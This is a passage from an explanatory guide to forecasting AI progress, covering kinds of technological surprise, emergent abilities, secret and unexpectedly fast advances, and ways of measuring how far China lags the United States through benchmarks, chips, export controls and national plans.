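| 2. The revelation of another party's secret progress | Soviet production of biological agents, which Moscow had promised to stop | Britain's decoding of German Enigma messages |
| 3. Faster progress than expected ("temporal surprise") | North Korea's nuclear programme | British radar in 1940 |
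| 4. A new use of existing technology | Airliners as weapons on 11 September 2001 | German tank tactics in the invasion of France |

The last example is the clearest. Germany's advantage in 1940 came from grouping its tanks with infantry and aircraft and sending them against weak points in the French line, at a time when its famous heavy tanks did not yet exist.

The other examples are harder to place in a single row. The United States developed stealth aircraft in a highly classified programme, so for Soviet planners they were secret progress as well as a breakthrough. The aircraft also built on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. The National Academies credit British radar with better range and accuracy than German radar, but many historians give more credit to the telephone lines and control rooms that turned its readings into orders for pilots, which would make it a new use.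 The British hid the machine that helped them break Enigma and revealed it only in the mid-1970s, three decades after the war.

Surprise also depends on the observer. The committee defines it as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience, so the same event can surprise a minister but not an engineer. Classifying an AI case therefore requires stating who expected what.

### Breakthroughs and sudden jumps

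The usual example of a breakthrough in AI is the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights. Its five best guesses were all wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up and about 28% and 26% for the winners in 2010 and 2011.

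Nobody seems to have published a forecast for 2012. But most other entrants relied on hand-designed visual features, which suggests that they did not expect a neural network to win. At the earlier pace of about two and a half percentage points a year, reaching an error rate of 15.3% would have taken about four more years.

The ImageNet result was less clearly a breakthrough. Researchers had used networks of this kind since the 1980s, and the Toronto team trained theirs on graphics chips made for video games. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland had already won smaller image contests with the same combination. Someone who followed those contests would probably have called the ImageNet result a new use of existing technology.

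AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, has also measured technological jumps by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. In 37 historical technology trends, it found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once on at least one measure. They include the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any before it.

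Large jumps do happen, but a forecaster can't use these figures to estimate how often, because AI Impacts looked for trends in which people already suspected a jump. A century's worth of progress is also an easy threshold to meet where progress has been very slow, and meeting it may not matter much in practice. The *Great Eastern*, for example, lost money as a passenger ship. In AI, the threshold is almost impossible to meet because few benchmarks stay useful for even ten years.

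Some apparent jumps in AI ability may come from how tests are scored. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models "emergent" if small models lacked it and larger ones had it. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then accuracy rose sharply. If abilities appear like this, forecasters can't predict them from past scores.

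Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that a smooth improvement can look like a jump if the test gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. If a model gets each symbol of a ten-symbol answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy on each symbol | Chance that the whole answer is right |
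|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, a model's progress from 50% to 70% accuracy on each part of an answer hardly shows in the final score, while the same-sized step from 80% to nearly 100% looks like a sudden new ability. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums, its scores improved fairly smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which rewards near misses. They could also make image-recognition models seem to improve suddenly by choosing the scoring rule.

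This explains many of the reported jumps, but perhaps not all. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models stayed at chance level on some tests until their error in predicting text fell below a certain value, even when the scoring was gradual. Whatever its cause, a jump is real for someone who needs a correct total, because a nearly correct one is useless to them.

If a smoother measure is available before a jump, such as accuracy on each symbol, a forecaster can project it and convert it into the final score. If no such measure is available, or if the change would come from a new method, she needs a separate jump term, which is a stated chance each year that the quantity leaves its trend. Even a 5% yearly chance gives about a 19% chance of a jump over four years.

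### Progress that outsiders could not see

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none. Google DeepMind didn't announce the result until the end of January 2016, so anyone who forecast the first win over a professional that winter was forecasting something that had already happened. Shortly before the announcement, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's researchers were getting close to a program that could win at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest earlier Go programs, had guessed that beating a top player might take ten years.

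Lee Sedol was misled by old information when he predicted that he would win his March match against AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He had seen its October games, but the program had five more months to improve, and he lost 4–1. Secrecy explains only a small part of the surprise, because it hid about three months of progress, while Coulom's guess was off by about eight years.

A similar mixture occurred in July 2025, when an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold by year's end below 20%, although under slightly stricter criteria. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time.

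The largest case so far is OpenAI's work in mathematics in autumn 2026. The company began training a new internal model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether a fluid's smooth motion can break down. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced much broader results, in 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Nobody outside the company could use the model, which OpenAI described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its newest public model.

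Outsiders were at most about six weeks behind, too short a time for secrecy to be the main explanation. The model's pace also surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had told Sky News that AI went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a leading researcher within the year. Scientific American quotes Córdoba, who helped devise the approach used in the Navier–Stokes solution, as saying that a solution would be "a big surprise for us". Two other mathematicians said they had just settled a related problem that many people saw as a step towards it, so some specialists were probably less surprised than others.

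How much the manuscripts achieve is still uncertain. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI made its first withdrawals, of three preprints, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts (Retraction Watch, 2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

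A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the written proof, though Hansen thinks the code contains a solution. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

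OpenAI claims at least some progress on roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems it gave the model, and full solutions to about 6%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. OpenAI also says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises people to treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

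Secrecy can therefore make progress look larger than it is, as well as smaller. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, "exists" in the mathematical sense. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. Until others have checked the proof, a forecaster should give the claim a probability rather than count it as an achievement.

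By October, forecasters should not have assumed that the best public model was the best one in existence. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, presented ten results and mentioned an earlier one, from May, that came from a model the company had not yet released. A forecaster can allow for unreleased models by raising her estimate of where the frontier is now. If a measure doubles every six months and companies hold models back for three months, the real frontier is about 40% above the public one. She has to make this adjustment separately for each country, because a company that releases models quickly will seem closer to a rival that holds them back longer than it really is.

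### Progress that came sooner than expected

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, write that this was at least five years earlier than American intelligence had estimated. That seems a little too high, since the July 1948 CIA memorandum they cite gives mid-1953 as the most probable date, an error of about four years. The memorandum also gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even remotely possible, so the analysts' range was too narrow to include the actual date.

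FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, is a purer case of surprise at the speed of progress than the OpenAI manuscripts, because outsiders could follow the scores. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. By September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra had scored about 98%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different sets because Epoch AI had corrected faulty problems, but the corrections explain at most a small part of the rise. In 2024 Tao had looked at some of the original FrontierMath problems, which were generally easier than those in Tier 4, and expected them to resist AI for at least several years.

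R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was a surprise about how far China lagged the United States in AI. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. That September, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, about four months later, on 20 January 2025. By DeepSeek's own measurements, R1 matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. A week after the release, the chip maker Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day.

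Langan Riekhof and Lin call R1 a strategic shock to American policymakers but not to most AI researchers. Chinese papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened, but policymakers seldom talked to the people who followed these. Langan Riekhof and Lin also blame a failure of imagination. R1 was also a new use of an old technique. American export controls had limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips, so its engineers tailored their software closely to the chips they had. Programmers had known how to do this for decades but had largely stopped because better chips kept arriving.

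An allowance for secret progress would not have helped Schmidt, because the evidence was public. He needed a wider interval, particularly on the early side, and probably needed to talk to someone who read Chinese papers. Past errors give a rough idea of how wide an interval should be. If forecasters of similar events have often misjudged the wait by a factor of two, someone who expects an event in six years should allow for anything between three and twelve years. The wait implied by the CIA's most probable date was wrong by a factor of more than four.

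### New uses of existing models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it a research preview. It was a chat version of the kind of language model that outside developers had been able to use since 2020. Two months later, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users. A forecaster watching only benchmark scores would have seen little change that winter.

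Google had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public. The National Academies' report describes a similar case from the Second World War. Germany tested metal strips that could confuse radar, then abandoned the project for fear that the British would learn of it. The British developed the same weapon anyway and used it against Germany. Germany and Google both understood the technology but were surprised by someone else's decision to use it.

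ChatGPT does not fit the fourth type perfectly, because it also involved some technical progress. OpenAI had trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, which made it more helpful. Langan Riekhof and Lin use a different scheme that separates new applications from unexpectedly fast adoption. ChatGPT fits the second category better, because chatbots already existed but had never had so many users.

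In the forum post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a forecaster admits to missing two developments. The first was that a chatbot would suddenly make people outside the field take the risks of AI seriously. The second was that companies would connect early general-purpose AI to the internet for profit, which made the old debates about whether an AI could escape from a sealed computer seem irrelevant. A commenter replied that in 2015 Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had described the financial incentive to deploy such systems, and that Sotala had returned to it in 2018. Another reader had bought the book containing the 2018 piece but never noticed it because it was in chapter 22.

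The same forecaster had made a similar mistake about Covid, predicting infections without allowing for people staying home when the hospitals filled up. The post suggests checking whether a forecast describes a coherent world. If AI can do much more by 2030 but companies, voters and governments behave as they do today, the forecaster has probably left something out.

Alexander Kott, who graded the forecasts of military technology for 2020, told the Army committee that surprise usually comes from when and how people deploy a technology, and seldom from the technology itself (National Academies, *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise*, 2026). This is a good reason to forecast capability and use separately. Use also depends on price, access and law, so it can grow quickly while capability barely changes. For example, one commenter on the forum post expects AI art to spread even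 if it is clearly worse than the best human art, because it costs so much less.

### Progress that failed to arrive

The warning office's scheme has no type for technology that people expect but do not get. The omission is understandable in an office that looks for threats, but these surprises also harm planning. Langan Riekhof and Lin include one military case, in which American intelligence agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but US forces found no evidence of them after the invasion.

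The best-known AI case is the driverless car. In August 2016 Ford said it would put fully autonomous cars without steering wheels into a commercial ride service in 2021. A month later John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. Private car ownership is still common in those cities. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022.

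Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. A forecast of "a commercial driverless taxi by 2021" would therefore have been right. By April 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities, and the Chinese company Baidu reported a similar number that autumn. Both companies' cars work only in areas the companies have prepared for, and the rides are a tiny share of all car journeys. The technology arrived roughly on time in the Phoenix suburbs but is many years late almost everywhere else.

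The other famous example comes from Hinton, one of the winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest. In November 2016 he said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, because it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 *Works in Progress* article that American hospitals were offering a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year and that vacancy rates had never been higher.

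Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He is partly right, since programs have often done as well as doctors in tests on single tasks, such as spotting pneumonia. But they tend to do worse in hospitals whose scans differ from the ones they were trained on, and insurers and regulators are slow to let a machine sign a diagnosis. Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent little more than a third of their time reading images. Advising students in 2016 to avoid the field amounted to a forecast about jobs, and that forecast has been wrong so far.

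The cases of driverless cars and radiologists are a reason to allow for later dates as well as earlier ones, even after several developments have arrived sooner than expected. This applies especially to anything that needs machines to work safely in unfamiliar places or institutions to change their rules. A forecaster who gives driverless taxis a 50% chance of carrying most of a country's taxi passengers by 2030 should also write down the chance that they still won't by 2040. Few of the people who gave dates for driverless cars in 2016 seem to have written down a similar estimate.

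## Choosing what to forecast for one country

Anyone forecasting how one country's AI will develop through 2030 first has to choose a quantity that a grader can measure. The table lists the usual candidates.

| Quantity | Decision it helps with | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the country's best model | Preparing for what its companies or armed forces could do | A country can have one excellent model and too few chips to run many copies |
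| Lag behind the leading country | Export rules, or how far the leader can afford to slow down | It can shrink because the leader stalled |
| Stock of AI chips | Trade policy and power supply | Chips differ enormously, and companies also rent them abroad |
| Adoption | Schooling, employment and industrial policy | Someone who tried a chatbot once may count the same as a firm that rebuilt its work around AI |
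| Official targets | Guessing where public money and regulation will go | They express what a government wants |

The gap in scores between two countries can shrink while the lag in time stays the same. Suppose the leader's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by 14 points a year and another country follows six months behind, so it is seven points short. If both countries later improve at half that speed and the lag is still six months, the gap falls to three and a half points.

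American policy debates mostly use the lag. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the United States slows down by more than its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. A forecast of the lag can't settle a decision if no lag, however large or small, would change anyone's mind, so whoever commissions one should first say what size of lag would change the decision.

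### Which models count as the country's

Epoch AI assigns each model to the country of the organisation that developed it, but some organisations are hard to place. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner. Epoch AI counted it as both American and British in its data to December 2025, but as only American in its data from May 2026. Britain therefore shared the credit for Gemini 3 Pro, which outscored OpenAI's newest model at the time, under the earlier classification but not under the later one.

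A model's developer and its training site can also be in different countries. Chinese companies rent computing power elsewhere in Asia, so one might train a model in Malaysia on American chips. A forecast of electricity demand or the effect of an export rule depends on where the chips are, while the developer's country matters more to someone worried about who controls the model.

Users may be in yet another country. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models hosted on local servers. A San Francisco startup, Polsia, moved most of its work to a model from MiniMax in Shanghai and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. These cases show both Chinese capability and American adoption, and a forecast of "China's AI" could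 include or exclude them.

A workable rule for most purposes is to count a model as Chinese if a company based in mainland China did most of the training, wherever the chips were, and outsiders could test the model before the deadline. The words "most of the training" matter because a company in another country can download a Chinese model, train it a little further and release it under a new name.

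### How to compute a lag

To compute a lag, take the score $S$ that the country's best model reached on its release date $D$. Then find $T$, the earliest date on which the leading country had a model scoring at least $S$:

$$\text{lag}=D-T$$

In the May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.60. The first American model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.45 and came out on 18 November 2025. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

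If Gemini counted as British, the first American model at that level would be OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, and the lag would fall by more than three weeks, to 130 days.

The 153-day figure slightly understates China's lag, because Gemini 3 Pro scored almost two points higher than Kimi K2.6. American developers passed Kimi's score of 151.60 sometime between GPT-5, an earlier record-holder that scored 150.00 on 7 August 2025, and Gemini. (OpenAI released a more expensive version, GPT-5 Pro, in between.) Counting from GPT-5 gives 256 days, which overstates the lag because GPT-5 scored lower than Kimi. A straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini crosses Kimi's score in late September, which gives 208 days. The same data therefore support a lag of five, seven or more than eight months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a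 smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which makes the result depend less on any single release.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It is shortest when the follower releases a model, then grows by a day every day until the follower improves again. Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind on 20 April. If no better Chinese model had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have been 191 days. Epoch AI accounts for this by averaging the lag over every day.

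The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, and for Gemini 3 Pro from about 151 to 161. The errors in the two scores are partly shared, because both depend on the same estimates of how hard each benchmark is. The large overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't rule out a lag. To account for the shared errors, Epoch AI draws many random samples from its benchmark results, recalculates every score for each sample, and compares the two models within it.

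Scores also change when Epoch AI updates the index. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.60 in the December edition and 146.46 in the May edition, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A forecaster should name the edition that will be used to grade the forecast, or specify that both countries' scores must come from the same edition.

### Why published estimates disagree

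Two government bodies have measured the lag themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks and found a lag of four to seven months (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the simple subtraction to another broad index, from the firm Artificial Analysis.

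| Source | Follower | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese model | ECI | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model | ECI | 4 on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 |
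| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |

Epoch AI's two estimates of how far open models lagged in 2026 differ only in how they treat near-ties. Under the four-month figure, an open model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader if it does better in at least 5% of the random samples. Under the six-month figure, its score has to be higher outright. The open models were also eight points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the frontier. Four months is therefore the lowest of three estimates for the same models, and quoting it without the rule for ties leaves out why it is lower than the six-month figure.

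The gap between two months and eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed itself to a set of benchmarks before it saw the results. It then estimated each model's ability with a method from school examinations, in which a model with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of contest mathematics, at most three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but these tests were too easy to show how far apart the models were. DeepSeek scored 44% on CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The scores on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles were 46% and 79%. Over all the tests, CAISI's figures imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times DeepSeek's.

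A gap in percentage points can be misleading for the same reason. Stanford University found that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to MeriTalk, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3%. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how quickly scores on that scale were rising.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks on company networks, it matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI trusts the results from the longer tests less because it has few of them, and it warns against applying either result to other skills. Open models from early and mid-2025 were six to ten months behind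 on AISI's tests, so the lag in hacking seems to have shortened.

That improvement may not last. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. A follower can be fewer months behind than before and still have a larger gap in ability to close.

This helps explain the contradictory reactions to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited results from the evaluator Arena, where K3 beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in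 the software that runs Chrome, K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so about 20 times. Both accounts can be right because they concern different skills. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that an unofficial, preliminary score on ECI, a measure of general capability, put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

For late 2026, a planner could reasonably start from a lag of six to eight months on broad measures of capability. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months. The four-month figures are also defensible, but they depend on lenient rules or narrower tests.

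### Errors that the subtraction hides

All these estimates leave out unreleased models, and Epoch AI warns that the public lag therefore tends to understate the actual lag. The error can change quickly. For example, if American laboratories paused releases for safety reasons, the public lag would shorten even if they kept improving their models internally.

Tuning models to well-known tests also makes the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't practise on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because people who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly. CAISI guarded against this by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented and checking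 that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results.

Even an accurate estimate of the lag can be a poor guide to the future if the follower depends on the leader. One form of dependence is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic says Chinese companies have done this on a large scale without permission, and that this is one reason they have stayed close. Anthropic has an interest in the claim, because it sells the models concerned and campaigns for tighter export controls. Tom's Hardware reports that several of the Chinese companies deny it. thezvi, an independent writer, also believes Kimi K3 was trained partly on Claude's outputs, though he thinks this is nowhere near the whole explanation.

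Distillation helps a company follow the leader more than it helps it overtake, because the method needs a better model to copy. A forecaster who sees the lag fall from eight months to six should therefore hesitate to extrapolate to zero. The lag could also grow if American companies hide more of their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts, as Anthropic has been trying to do. It is hard to say by how much, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they rely on distillation.

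### Chips, export controls and power

A forecast of China's chip stock needs a unit other than the number of chips, because chips differ widely in performance. A forecast that China will make a million AI chips a year could come true without a planner learning much about the country's computing power. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin. The Rubin chip does 25 times as many low-precision operations a second and moves data to and from memory about five times as fast, but has only twice as much memory. A million Ascend chips would therefore equal 40,000 Rubin chips in operations per second and 500,000 in memory capacity.

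The United States has far more total AI computing power than China on any of these measures. 80,000 Hours puts the American total at roughly 16 times China's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A shortage of money is part of the reason for the gap. Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, said that Chinese AI companies, particularly startups, lack both chips and capital.

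Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, so the chip stock is a poor substitute for a forecast of capability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶, though it calls the second figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later and scored slightly higher on the ECI with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. Chips probably matter more for how many people can use a model at once and how many experiments a company can run before training its next model.

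The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and has since both loosened and tightened the rules. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. By late 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting computing power in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that Zhipu had delayed releases as a result, and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. A delay at one company is thin evidence about a whole country, but it suggests that rented chips mattered.

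Smuggled chips are harder to count. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. A forecaster who works from customs records and factory output will miss all of these, along with everything Chinese companies rent abroad. Because the rules have changed so often, it makes sense to write conditional forecasts, such as one for the chip stock if the late-2026 restrictions remain and another if Washington allows sales of newer chips.

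China's great advantage is electricity. It generates about twice as much as the United States, and cheap power helps it run less efficient chips. But Qian points out that industry uses almost two thirds of that electricity, and that power can't make up for missing chips and memory. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that energy won't be a serious obstacle for American companies through 2027 or 2028, but that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s. A forecast for 2030 should therefore give chips most of the weight, while one for 2036 would need to give power much more.

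Researchers are another input that people often misread. 80,000 Hours says that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more of them are staying there. Qian cites a study which found that, of 100 researchers of Chinese origin working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The two claims are compatible because the first concerns new graduates and the second concerns researchers who had already left China. The second group probably matters more for a forecast ending in 2030, since new graduates need several years to become senior researchers.

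### National plans as forecasts

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030. In August 2025 it added "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through the economy. Chan lists manufacturing, healthcare, scientific research, education and government services among the areas the two plans cover. A grader can treat the plans' targets like any other dated forecast.

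| Plan | Year | Target | Grade in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2020 | Core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | Met |
| 2017 | 2020 | Technology level with the world's most advanced | Too vague |
| 2017 | 2025 | Core AI industry above 400 billion yuan | Met early |
| 2017 | 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Met on a lenient reading |
| 2017 | 2030 | Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan | Apparently met early |
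| 2017 | 2030 | China leads the world overall and is its main centre of AI innovation | Open |
| AI Plus | 2027 | Uptake of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products above 70% | Open, measure unclear |
| AI Plus | 2030 | The same, above 90% | Open, measure unclear |

The plan's targets were much too low as forecasts of the AI industry's size. China's industry ministry reported a core industry of about 500 billion yuan in 2023, two years before the 400 billion target was due. Early in 2026, it said it expected the 2025 figure to be above 1.2 trillion yuan, more than three times the target for that year and also above the target for 2030.

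That success means less than it seems to, because the plan does not define the core AI industry tightly. Published estimates of the industry's size in 2020 range from just over 150 billion yuan to about twice that. The ministry that reports the figure also decides which companies count toward it, and since 2017 many companies have chosen to label their products as AI. The plan's targets for "related" industries, 5 trillion yuan by 2025 and 10 trillion by 2030, are even harder to grade because almost any industry that uses software could count as related.

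Whether China met its technical target for 2025 depends on how one reads the word "some". Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which would satisfy a lenient grader, but a strict one would point out that every model at the frontier of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The 2030 target is harder to meet because it requires China to lead overall. A forecaster could make it precise by asking whether the highest-scoring model on a named index at the end of 2030 will be Chinese, though the government could reasonably object that its target also covered the use of AI in places such as factories and hospitals.

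The AI Plus targets are percentages of an unstated total, which could be people, households, companies or devices sold. China's official internet research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, but this count includes people who use a chatbot only occasionally, and the programme does not specify this measure. If a grader counted new phones with AI features instead, the target of 70% by 2027 might be easy to meet.

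Qian warns that people abroad often mistake the ambitions in Chinese policy papers for achievements. A target is still useful evidence of what officials will fund and whom they will promote. It should raise a forecast of adoption somewhat, particularly in public services, but have much less influence on a forecast of when Chinese models will catch up.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company near the frontier, so the lag of their best model is a poor guide to the AI their people can use. France has a well-known developer, Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored about 135 on the ECI in May 2025. Comparing across two editions of the index, that was roughly eight months after the first American model reached that score. But a French company could pay to use a better American model on the day it came out.

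For such a country, the forecaster should ask which models its people will be able to use, on what terms, and how many will use them. As AISI points out, developers can't withdraw open-weight models once people have downloaded them, so a country with enough chips to run them can count on being no further behind the frontier than the best open model. In early 2026, that gap was four to six months. Access to better models depends on foreign companies and governments. The US government could restrict American models or press its allies to avoid Chinese ones, and El Financiero reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models in the United States.

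Price may matter more than those few months. El Financiero describes a test in which seven models built the same website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most produced a fully working site. Anthropic's Fable 5 did it for $48.99, Kimi K3 for $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max for $4.08. A small firm in Kenya or Portugal that needs a website has little reason to care which country's models lead on research mathematics.

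A useful forecast for Portugal might therefore be the share of firms with ten or more employees that use AI every week in 2030, as measured by a named official survey. A second forecast could cover the case where American companies restrict access for foreign customers. The forecaster should check that the survey measures regular use and that the statistics office plans to keep the same question through 2030.

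## Extrapolating trends and modelling inputs

Once a forecaster has chosen a quantity and measured its current level, she can project it to 2030 in two ways. She can extend the past trend, which is quick but leaves out causes. Or she can forecast the money, chips and methods that go into AI and estimate what they will produce. This second method needs an assumption at every step, but it helps her see why a trend might change.

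### Fitting a line to a logarithm

Many quantities in AI multiply, growing by roughly the same percentage each month. If a quantity starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $D$ days, its value after $t$ days is

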